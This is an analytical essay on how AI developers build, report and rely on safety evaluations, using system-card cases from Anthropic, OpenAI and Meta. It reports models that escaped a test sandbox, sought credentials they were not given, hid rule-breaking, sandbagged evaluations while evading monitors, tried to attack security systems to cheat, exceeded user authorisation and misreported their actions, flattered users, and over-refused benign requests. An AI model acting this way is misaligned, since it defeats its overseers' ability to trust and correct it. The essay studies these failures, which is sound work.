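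Someone inside the company therefore has a formal chance to object to a weak test before the decision. But the description doesn't show whether the internal report separates validated tests from new ones, or how often reviewers' objections change the report. The description also covers only catastrophic risks. For everyday categories such as self-harm, Anthropic describes policy experts who read the results and transcripts, but no similar chain of reports.

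Anthropic has tried one direct check on whether its public account matches its internal one. Before publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section, along with relevant internal Slack discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented those discussions or left out important concerns. The card includes the model's response, which described the section as a fair summary. The card for Claude Opus 5 includes a similar review. This is more than most system cards offer, but Anthropic chose the material and developed the model that reviewed it, and the check covered only one part of the card.

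Later events can also show how incomplete a card was. In its July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic assessed the model's overall alignment risk, the risk that it behaves in ways its developer didn't intend, as very low. On its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) says it raised this estimate to low in August because recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain.

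### Anthropic's experimental tests

The most complete public history of a provisional safety test begins with the Opus 4.6 card in February 2026. Anthropic's standard single-turn tests were nearly saturated, so the company created a second set and labelled it "experimental, higher-difficulty evaluations".

A model generated the new prompts, and Anthropic then made the harmful requests less explicit. In one example, a request to recruit vulnerable teenagers for sex work became a question about finding young people without family support and offering them housing and jobs. Anthropic also added elaborate justifications to the harmless requests, such as a student's account of a thesis. The set had 140,000 prompts, all in English, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts in each of 14 policy areas. Anthropic warned that it would probably modify the prompts further.

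Anthropic compared the results with its standard scores across seven languages. A comparison with the standard scores in English is fairer, and the card contains the figures for it:

| Model | Harmless responses, standard | Harmless responses, harder | Benign requests refused, standard | Benign requests refused, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
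| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

The harmful prompts in the experimental set were barely harder than the standard ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly better on them. The comparison isn't perfect, because only the standard set included a new category on high-yield explosives. But if disguising a request had made it much harder to recognise, the scores should have fallen by more than a fraction of a point.

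The benign prompts were more informative. Sonnet 4.5 refused only 0.04 percent of the standard ones in English but 8.50 percent of the elaborate ones. Anthropic found that the model tended to treat a long justification as a sign of deception. In one case, it refused to tell a user who claimed to be a medical student which symptoms suggest chemical exposure. The provisional test revealed a real weakness that the established test had missed, although the weakness was gone in Opus 4.6.

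Claude Sonnet 4.6, released later that month, gave harmless responses to 99.40 percent of the harder harmful prompts, the highest score so far. Anthropic took this to demonstrate strong refusal performance when a user's intent is less explicit. But the model scored almost the same, 99.39 percent, on the standard harmful prompts in English. The section heading still included the word "experimental", but the text below no longer warned that the prompts were likely to change.

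In April Anthropic ran the tests on Mythos Preview with 1,000 prompts per category instead of 5,000. Mythos Preview scored 99.14 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 99.19 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.27. If each model answered every harmful prompt once with its thinking mode and once without, the gap between the highest and lowest scores amounts to about 36 responses out of 28,000 per model. The published margins of error, about 0.1 points on each score, cover that gap. They may be too narrow, because several prompts were versions of the same request and their results are unlikely to be independent.

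Anthropic dropped the tests before the end of July. It explains in the Claude Opus 4.8 card that recent models had quickly saturated both the harmful and the benign prompts, and that the tests gave "little signal" beyond the original, smaller sets. It now prefers to have its policy experts update the standard prompts by hand. The Opus 5 card has no section on the experimental tests.

Anthropic documented this provisional test well. It gave the reason for the test, reported the results separately, and announced and explained its retirement. But many readers may have missed the warning that the tests were experimental. The abstract of the Opus 4.6 card calls them "new, higher-difficulty assessments" and leaves out the word "experimental", so someone who read only the abstract would have thought the tests were more settled than they were.

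Anthropic also didn't label every new test "experimental". It added explosives prompts to the standard set for Opus 4.6 and immediately included them in the total, and it did the same with controlled substances prompts for Mythos Preview. The label seems to have described how the prompts were generated rather than a lack of validation. A reader can't assume that a test without the label has passed an additional check.

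### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI also responded to saturation by writing harder tests, but it drew them from real conversations in its products. The safety scores in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) come from these tests, called Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well. A program or model checks whether each output breaks OpenAI's policies. The scores are for the model alone, without the extra safeguards in OpenAI's products.

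OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, produced disallowed output in 29.7 percent of the gore tests. If these tests resembled the hardest one in 1,000 conversations and the model handled all the others correctly, its failure rate in ordinary use would be about 0.03 percent. OpenAI doesn't publish the information needed to calculate the actual rate, so readers can't tell from the score how often users see such content.

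Selecting past failures can also distort comparisons between models. Two equally good models might each fail in 2 percent of conversations, with half of those failures in common. If the developer builds a test entirely from the older model's failures, and each model behaves as it did before, the older one scores zero and the newer one scores 50 percent. OpenAI doesn't specify which models' failures it used, so improvements over the oldest models in the card may be overstated. Selection is less likely to explain a decline, because it tends to favour the newer model.

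GPT-5.5 Instant did decline in several categories. The table shows the share of responses that met OpenAI's policies in four of the eight categories, for this model and three earlier GPT Instant versions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from GPT-5.3 Instant.

| Type of content | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 | Version 5.3 | Version 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 84.4% | 76.6% | 86.7% | 70.3%* |
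| Sexual content | 93.2% | 94.0% | 85.7% | 80.6%* |
| Hate | 92.3% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4% | 90.8% | 84.5% | 81.0% |

OpenAI describes the new model as comparable to its predecessor in every category except gore and sexual content, and defines "comparable" as not significantly different. By this definition, hate counts as comparable even though its score fell by 7.7 points, more than the significant 5.1-point fall in sexual content. The hate test probably has fewer conversations or more variable results. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations alongside the scores, so readers can't tell how large a decline the test could miss.

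Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a gradual decline. The score for sexual content involving minors fell in three consecutive releases, by 11.4 points in total, but the card reports a significance test only for the last drop, of 3.5 points. The whole decline may still be due to chance or to small changes in the test. OpenAI could check this with one more significance test, between the first and last models in the table.

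### Labels and revised scores

The same card reports a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In the test, simulated attackers adapt their approach over a conversation. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant, but OpenAI explicitly warns that the results are "directional rather than definitive". It says it is still changing the test's structure and is sharing interim results for transparency.

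It also gives a technical reason for caution. The score measures how well the model holds up in the worst case, so when attackers have many attempts, the model must resist every one and the grader must judge every response correctly. Suppose the model resists all 50 attempts, but the grader wrongly marks 1 percent of its responses as harmful. If those errors are independent and one is enough to count as a successful attack, the model passes only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, of the time. A change in this score could therefore come from the grader as easily as from the model.

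The caveat is reasonable, but it also suits the developer because the result was bad. A developer that calls a decline provisional should call a later improvement on that test provisional too, unless it has validated the test in between. Anthropic attached its experimental label to very good scores, so developers don't use such labels only to excuse poor ones.

Developers also change tests between cards and recalculate the old scores. OpenAI merged "harassment" into "hate", renamed "violence" to "gore" without changing the test, and adjusted its health benchmark scores for response length, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. On HealthBench, the main version of that benchmark, the adjustment reduced the new model's lead over GPT-5.3 Instant from 3.0 points to 1.8. OpenAI prints both sets of scores and the average response lengths, so readers can see how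 the adjustment changed the results.

By contrast, several recent Anthropic cards attribute differences in earlier models' scores to "routine evaluation updates". As the self-harm results showed, such updates can change a score by tens of points and reverse a ranking. The Opus 4.8 card is more useful because it names the new grader and simulated user, although Anthropic expected the new single-turn scores to differ only slightly.

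A company can also revise a card after publishing it. On 6 March 2026, 17 days after the date on the Sonnet 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered two of the model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. A better detection system had found nine more cases in which the model reached an answer in an unintended way. Anthropic marked all nine as wrong, which lowered the main score from 74.72 to 74.01 percent. For a version of the test with several agents working together, Anthropic reran 11 flagged problems without the leaked material, and the agents still solved five. In the revised Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports that 8 of 11 problems remained correct when rerun the same way.

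Those reruns suggest that the correction to the main score was, if anything, too harsh, because the model might have solved some of the nine problems legitimately. But Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. The other configurations' scores may still count answers that the new system would reject, so the card now compares a corrected score with uncorrected ones. Anthropic discloses this in the changelog at the front of the card, but people who already copied the old score may never see it.

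### What developers leave out

A system card contains what the developer decided to publish. On the Transparency Hub, Anthropic mentions additional evaluations and refers readers to the system cards for its "complete publicly reported" results. This wording allows for unpublished results but doesn't confirm that any exist. Anthropic publishes other material in its Risk Reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months. These cover its security controls and deployment safeguards as well as the models.

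Short summaries leave out more than the full cards do. For three models released in September and October 2026, Anthropic's summaries highlight political even-handedness and honesty for Sonnet 5.5, election integrity and resistance to misuse for Haiku 5.5, and disordered eating for Opus 5.5. A reader who wants to compare all three models on one of these topics has to open the full cards. The summaries also include less favorable results. Opus 5.5, for instance, scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on disordered eating, at 95.64 percent compared with 96.89.

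Developers sometimes publish a disappointing test result and respond to it with evidence they don't publish. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 96.3 percent on a test of emotional reliance, down from 99.5 percent for GPT-5.3 Instant, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI says that it saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, and that it will investigate the disparities between the two kinds of testing. Evidence from real users is probably the better guide, but OpenAI gives no figures for it, so readers can't tell whether the trial was large enough to detect a problem.

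Companies disclose other omissions and give a reason. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons only with automated tests, without experts or human participants, because the model was less capable than others it had already tested more thoroughly. If a stronger model doesn't cross a danger threshold, a weaker one probably doesn't either. This argument depends on the stronger model also being stronger in that particular field, but Haiku 5.5 beat two larger models on one part of one biology test.

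Tests of a standard model can show what it probably has in common with a more powerful version, but they can't set an upper limit on what the more powerful version can do. This matters for the dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro. Critics objected in 2026 that OpenAI had released this model without a published safety evaluation of its own, and OpenAI has generally used the name "Pro" for versions that use more computing power on each answer. For GPT-5.5 Instant, by contrast, OpenAI later ran tests at a much higher reasoning setting than customers get, and it treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity based on the results.

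When an evaluation is missing, outsiders also cannot tell whether the developer didn't run the tests, ran them and found nothing new, or found something it preferred not to publish. The absence of a card is good evidence of poor disclosure, but it does little to show which of these happened.

### Selective reporting

Even when every published number is accurate, choosing which numbers to publish can mislead. Suppose that a developer has five checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. All five are equally good, and the developer measures each with a standard error of 3 points. Chance will make some look better than others. If the developer publishes only the highest score, its expected value is

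$$E[\text{highest score}]=\mu+c_n\times SE$$

Here μ is the true score, *n* is the number of checkpoints and *c* is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For five checkpoints, *c* is about 1.16, so the published score will be about 3.5 points too high on average.

| Equally good versions tested | *c* | Average overstatement with a standard error of 3 points |
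|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 6.0 points |

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If all five checkpoints face the same questions, an unusually easy set raises every score and doesn't affect which checkpoint comes first. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the overstatement from choosing the top scorer falls to about 2.5 points. If the checkpoints differ in ability, part of the winner's lead is real. The developer can remove the bias by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new questions.

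A company can publish its best result without deceiving readers. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's willingness to help with malicious programming, it ran each model with and without a reminder to consider whether a file was malicious, and published the better result for each model. It disclosed this and explained that it now uses the reminder only on models whose results improve with it. The published score therefore describes the planned product, though it may be slightly too high. If the two settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the score would be too high by about half a standard error on average.

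For dangerous capabilities, a bias towards high scores is the cautious choice, because a developer who overstates a model's ability to help with weapons will probably apply too many safeguards. Choosing the highest refusal score would probably lead to too few, because it would overstate the model's safety. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 and used the scores from all of them in its final assessment, because some did better in biology and others in cybersecurity.

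### The dispute over Llama 4

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-known case of a developer promoting one model's score while releasing another. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for its Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Verge and TechCrunch reported that the rating, which put Maverick in second place, belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version developers could download. Meta had disclosed this in its announcement, but not prominently.

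LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy didn't match what LMArena expected from developers. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to TechCrunch. The word "experimental" was accurate, but it did little to help readers because Meta used the customised model's score to promote a different version.

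In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. If all 27 had been equally good and independently measured, the top score would have been about two standard errors too high by chance. The variants probably did differ in quality, so chance can't explain the whole result. But readers who see only one score can't correct for this selection unless they know about the other 26 variants.

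Meta was also accused of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, publicly denied this, and nobody has published proof of it. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was well placed to hear about this, but he hadn't run the Llama 4 team and was by then a critic of the company's direction. His account supports the charge of selective reporting, which the LMArena episode had already shown in one case, but it doesn't establish that Meta trained on test questions.

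### Reasons for keeping a result internal

Developers can have good reasons not to publish a result. For one, the test may not be ready. A faulty grader can make a safe model look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe, and a published number is hard to take back. Anthropic, for example, first tried out its election-integrity conversations internally. By October 2026, it was featuring them in its summary of Haiku 5.5, which responded appropriately throughout 99 percent of the conversations without a system prompt.

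The results eventually came out, so that history is consistent with a real trial period. But Anthropic hasn't explained what the test had to achieve before publication, so it could also have been waiting for scores to improve. Immaturity is a weaker excuse for withholding results if the developer has already used them to support a release, or if the test remains "in development" for several models. A developer can publish results from an immature test with a suitable warning, even when they are unfavourable, as OpenAI did with its jailbreak results.

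Some tests contain dangerous information. A set of questions about making a pathogen could help someone make it, and a detailed description of a successful jailbreak could help others repeat it. This is a strong reason to withhold the questions and answers, but usually not the score. For example, OpenAI publishes its models' scores on 350 virology questions that the nonprofit SecureBio has kept private. The models scored higher than the median expert, who got 22.1 percent.

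A score can be sensitive if attackers could use it to find the weakest safeguard. The developer then has reason to delay publication until it has fixed the problem, or to give the result to a government or another trusted outsider. Withholding it from everyone would protect the developer's reputation as well as the public, and outsiders couldn't tell which motive mattered more.

The last common reason is to prevent contamination. OpenAI gives this reason for a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, which it created with the firm Gryphon Scientific and has never published. Again, this is a reason to withhold the questions, not the results. When the questions are private, outsiders can't check them for the wrong answers and unfair grading that auditors found in public benchmarks. The developer can partly address this by letting an outside expert inspect the questions under a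 confidentiality agreement, and preventing contamination is not a reason to refuse.

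## What weight do unvalidated tests carry in release decisions?

Unvalidated tests carry a good deal of weight in release decisions, but they are better grounds for caution than for release. A worrying result can justify safeguards or more testing even if it might be a false alarm. A reassuring result justifies a release only if the test would probably have caught the problem, and developers don't yet know whether a new test would. In the recent decisions that developers have described in some detail, they also relied on expert trials, comparisons with older models and the opinions of their own staff.

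### How a result enters a decision

A developer can use a test result to rule out a dangerous capability, to rule one in, to decide whether to test further, or as one consideration in an overall judgement. The test must meet different requirements for each use.

Failing a test can rule out a dangerous capability if every model with that capability would pass. Anthropic used automated research tasks this way, reasoning that a model that failed them lacked skills it would need to speed up AI research substantially. Claude Mythos Preview did so well on the tasks that Anthropic stopped counting them as evidence that the model lacked this capability. But passing them didn't prove that the model had it, because a model may complete well-defined tasks and still be unable to manage a long project.

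To show that a model has a dangerous capability, a developer needs a test that only a dangerous model would pass. Most knowledge tests don't qualify, since a model can answer questions about virology without being able to guide anyone through the laboratory work. One test that qualifies is asking the model to write an attack on real software, because people can run the attack and see whether it succeeds.

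*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes how test results can lead to further tests. In the simplest version, the developer compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it considers safe. If the new model might be close to a danger threshold, the developer tests it for "bottleneck" skills, which most people would need to cause severe harm but currently lack. If the model has those skills too, the developer may simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model's help. Developers may deliberately test more models than necessary, because missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra work. A benchmark score that is too low can end the inquiry before anyone runs the better tests, while one that is too high only leads to some extra testing. The Forum acknowledges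 that benchmark validity is "often under-assessed".

Other results inform a judgement without settling it. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts rated how much the model would help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. If a third of them had given a 4, Anthropic would have taken this as a sign that the model could help create new weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. The median rating was 2 and nobody gave a 4. If a third of all such experts would give a 4, the chance that none of 13 did so would be about 0.5 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the absence of 4s. But expert ratings may not reflect what a real attacker would gain, so Anthropic considered them alongside trials with biologists and automated tests.

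### How much one result should change the odds

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. It runs a test with well-understood errors, which misses 10 percent of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of safe ones. If the result is clear, the chance that the model is dangerous anyway is

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{clear})=\frac{0.10\times 0.10}{0.10\times 0.10+0.90\times 0.90}\approx 0.012$$

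Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test clears 10 of the dangerous ones and 810 of the safe ones, so 10 of the 820 cleared models, or 1.2 percent, are dangerous.

The developer doesn't know the miss rate of an unvalidated test. It might think the test is equally likely to miss 10 percent of dangerous models or 90 percent. For a single result, only the average of those rates matters, which is 50 percent. If the chance of danger starts at 10 percent, a clear result lowers it only to 5.8 percent. The table gives the chance of danger after each result, from the same starting point.

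| Test | Expected miss rate | False-alarm rate | After a clear result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well understood | 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 50% |
| Unvalidated, few false alarms | 50% | 10% | 5.8% | 36% |
| Unvalidated, many false alarms | 50% | 40% | 8.5% | 12% |

An alarm from an unvalidated test is still strong evidence that a model is unsafe if the test seldom flags safe models. If it flags 40 percent of safe models, neither an alarm nor a pass is strong evidence.

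Repeating an unvalidated test can add little evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a first clear result leaves a 5.8 percent chance that the model is dangerous. The developer then gets a second clear result, the test has few false alarms, and chance errors in the two runs are independent. If the developer knew that the test missed half of dangerous models, the chance of danger would fall to 3.3 percent. If the miss rate could be either 10 or 90 percent, the chance would fall only to 5.3 percent, because a test that misses nearly all dangerous models would probably produce two clear results anyway.

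These rates are invented, and developers seldom publish real ones. The starting figure is also a judgement, and it can matter more than the test. A developer that started at 1 percent would end at about 0.6 percent after the same clear result that left the other developer at 5.8 percent.

### Acting as if a threshold has been crossed

A developer can have good reason to apply safeguards without establishing that a model is dangerous. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much damage as the safeguards cost, and that the safeguards would prevent this damage. Then they are worth applying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2 percent. A clear result from the well-understood test brings the chance below that level. No single result from either unvalidated test does, so the developer should apply the safeguards whatever those tests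 find.

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having the capability covered by its CB-1 threshold, which is significant help to people with basic technical training in producing known types of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic considers it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold. It made this decision because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models, such as Sonnet 4.6, that it had conservatively treated the same way. It applied real-time filters, access controls, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model.

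Anthropic argues that when these safeguards are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold. It may also skip expensive human trials for models that don't advance the frontier, as it did with Haiku 5.5. This is reasonable if the safeguards work. If they often fail, the developer needs to know how dangerous the model is without them, and it may have skipped the trials that would help it find out.

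Anthropic reasoned differently about the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons. Opus 5 scored about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field and that Opus 5 was below the threshold. If Anthropic had misjudged Mythos 5, its judgment of Opus 5 would be affected too. Treating a model as CB-1 adds little burden because Anthropic already has the safeguards. CB-2 would presumably require stronger ones, which is a reason to want better evidence before applying them but also gives the company a motive to find that a model is below the threshold.

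Some of the biology tests behind such judgements are better grounded than others. Anthropic could compare Mythos Preview's results on a sequence-design task with the scores of 57 human specialists. But that comparison doesn't show whether a high score means the model could help someone make a weapon. According to the Mythos Preview card, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on what such evidence implies.

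The meaning of CB-2 also changed between April and July 2026. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, many models already gave "significant help" to the relevant groups simply by making them more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording to match its intention. By July, to reach the threshold, a model had to be able to substitute for the few specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to such weapons. The old wording was too loose to be useful, but when a developer rewrites a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the change clarifies the threshold or relaxes it.

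### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

Sometimes people notice a problem that no test measures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that OpenAI ran before launching a sycophantic model update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy, so they could have missed it even if they had been well validated. Some expert testers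 who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong call. It doesn't say who made the decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured the same kind of user rating, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, that OpenAI had added to the update's training signals. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and the more flattering model will then score better in the A/B test.

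Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That mistake is easier to see in hindsight, because testers may have similar doubts before many harmless launches. If they object to half of the seriously flawed updates and 10 percent of the sound ones, an objection raises the chance of a serious flaw from 10 percent to 36 percent. If they object to 40 percent of the sound ones, the chance rises only to 12 percent. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it, so it could have compared testers' earlier comments with what happened after each release, though five updates are too few for a precise estimate. Even a 12 percent chance might have justified a short delay, because postponing a chatbot update does little harm.

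OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process.

### Mythos Preview's one-day review and staff survey

Before deciding whether to release Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to decide whether its own staff should use it. It first kept an early version out of tools that can act on company systems and gave a team 24 hours to look for signs of misalignment. The team ran about a dozen lightweight checks in parallel, including automated audits, attempts to get the model to steal its own weights, and a replay of a week of real coding requests. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Research leadership reviewed the team's recommendation, and wider internal use began on 24 February 2026.

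The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic later found that early versions had used public websites to post details of an escape from an isolated test computer, searched for credentials that staff hadn't given them and, in rare cases, tried to hide rule-breaking. Anthropic explains that its automated auditor struggled to imitate very long sessions, and that the short deadline focused attention on the most blatant failures.

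The review was also unlikely to catch rare behaviour. Anthropic observed attempts at concealment in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, so the team would have needed at least 300,000 realistic interactions for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. The all-clear was therefore useful evidence against frequent sabotage but very weak evidence against rare recklessness. Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models.

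In April, Anthropic decided to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says its safety framework did not require this, and it had judged the catastrophic risks covered by the framework to be low. Established cyber tests couldn't measure the limits of the model's abilities. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, it solved all 35 of the tasks that Anthropic ran, on every attempt. Anthropic instead tested the model on real software, where it found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and turned many of them into working exploits. A working exploit needs little further validation as evidence of capability. It doesn't establish how often the model would succeed against well-defended targets, but a few real successes were enough reason to limit access.

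Anthropic had weaker evidence on whether Mythos Preview could replace its researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. It concluded that the model couldn't do either, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It concluded this mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. Anthropic describes this as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with employees and observations of their work.

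Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought there was a 50 percent chance of this after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

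A staff survey is useful because respondents have tried the model on long, messy tasks that benchmarks leave out. But it measures what they believe, and a company's employees may share assumptions about its models. The survey is also small. If the 18 respondents were a random sample, one positive answer would be compatible with anywhere from almost none to 27 percent of all such staff agreeing. Even a precise percentage wouldn't settle the question, since the one person who said yes might have found a better way to use the model. A follow-up discussion can help, but only if interviewers question the reassuring answers as closely as the alarming ones.

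In another survey, staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview improved productivity about fourfold compared with having no AI help. Anthropic estimated that this sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also depends on computing power. It thought that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times as much improvement in productivity. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply a power of about 0.19 (40<sup>0.19</sup> ≈ 2) and a current speed-up of about 1.3 times (4<sup>0.19</sup>). If the power were 0.5, the same fourfold improvement would double the pace of progress. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the power, which Anthropic estimated but doesn't state alongside the result.

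### GPT-6 Astra and the tests of its safeguards

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, its highest level of cyber capability. It based this on recent internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce a Critical model's risks during development as well as before release. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety measures, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework at the time.

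By 1 September, OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because of possible contamination, OpenAI built an internal version from 20 newer flaws, but it reports no outside validation of that set. The stronger evidence came from expert-led tests, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

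One way to meet the Critical threshold is to develop such exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's published examples cover fewer systems than "many" suggests, so the designation still involved judgement, and this time OpenAI made the cautious choice. One drawback is that the extra checks can interrupt users' legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

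Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was dangerous without safeguards, the release depended on them, and many of the tests of those safeguards were new. In one, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, and Astra never did. This looks like a large improvement, although Astra could still cheat at a rate too low for the test to detect.

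Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers and monitoring, and restricts access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the release on 3 September, reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI cautions that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. They still weaken any clear result that depends on the model trying its best.

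After the release, OpenAI updated some of the alignment tests by 22 September and added Astra's new results in an appendix, according to the system card's changelog (OpenAI, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This finding complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The two sets of tests may cover different situations, but a company that saw only its own results would have been too confident.

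OpenAI's announcements don't identify who approved the release. Under the company's framework, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, so that group was probably involved.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and didn't accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

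Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that OpenAI is still looking for a balance between persistence and staying within limits. The same tendency to push through obstacles could produce both the better performance and the overreach. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

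All of these articles draw on one Wall Street Journal report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They don't name the tests, give scores or explain how OpenAI validated the tests. They also don't identify who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but that doesn't mean she made it alone.

OpenAI may have had other reasons for caution. On 20 September, a different model had bypassed network restrictions during training, and the company then paused tool use by its most capable models. We can't tell how much this affected the decision. But withholding a model doesn't require very reliable tests. If the alarm was false, OpenAI loses some time and revenue but can release the model later, whereas a developer that releases a model after a false clear result may not be able to undo the harm.

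### Impressions and weak evidence

Critics often accuse developers of replacing saturated tests with impressions. Anthropic concedes much of this in the Mythos Preview card, acknowledging that it relies increasingly on subjective judgement and describing reports from internal users as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". An auditor can't check an executive's sense of how research is going in the way they can check a benchmark for wrong answers. People who want to release a model may also form a favourable impression more easily.

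Yet impressions have sometimes caught problems that formal tests missed. OpenAI's testers sensed something wrong with GPT-4o when the automated evaluations looked good, and monitored use of Mythos Preview revealed recklessness that the 24-hour review had missed. Impressions are most useful for raising concerns, and are harder to justify as grounds for ruling out a capability, because the developer rarely knows what its staff would have failed to notice.

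Developers reply that several weak sources can together support a judgement. The Frontier Model Forum holds that any method that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid. The arithmetic supports combining weak tests when their errors are independent. Suppose a developer starts with a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous and runs four such tests, each of which misses half of dangerous models and flags 10 percent of safe ones. If all four are clear, the chance of danger falls to 1.0 percent, slightly lower than after one clear result from the well-understood test.

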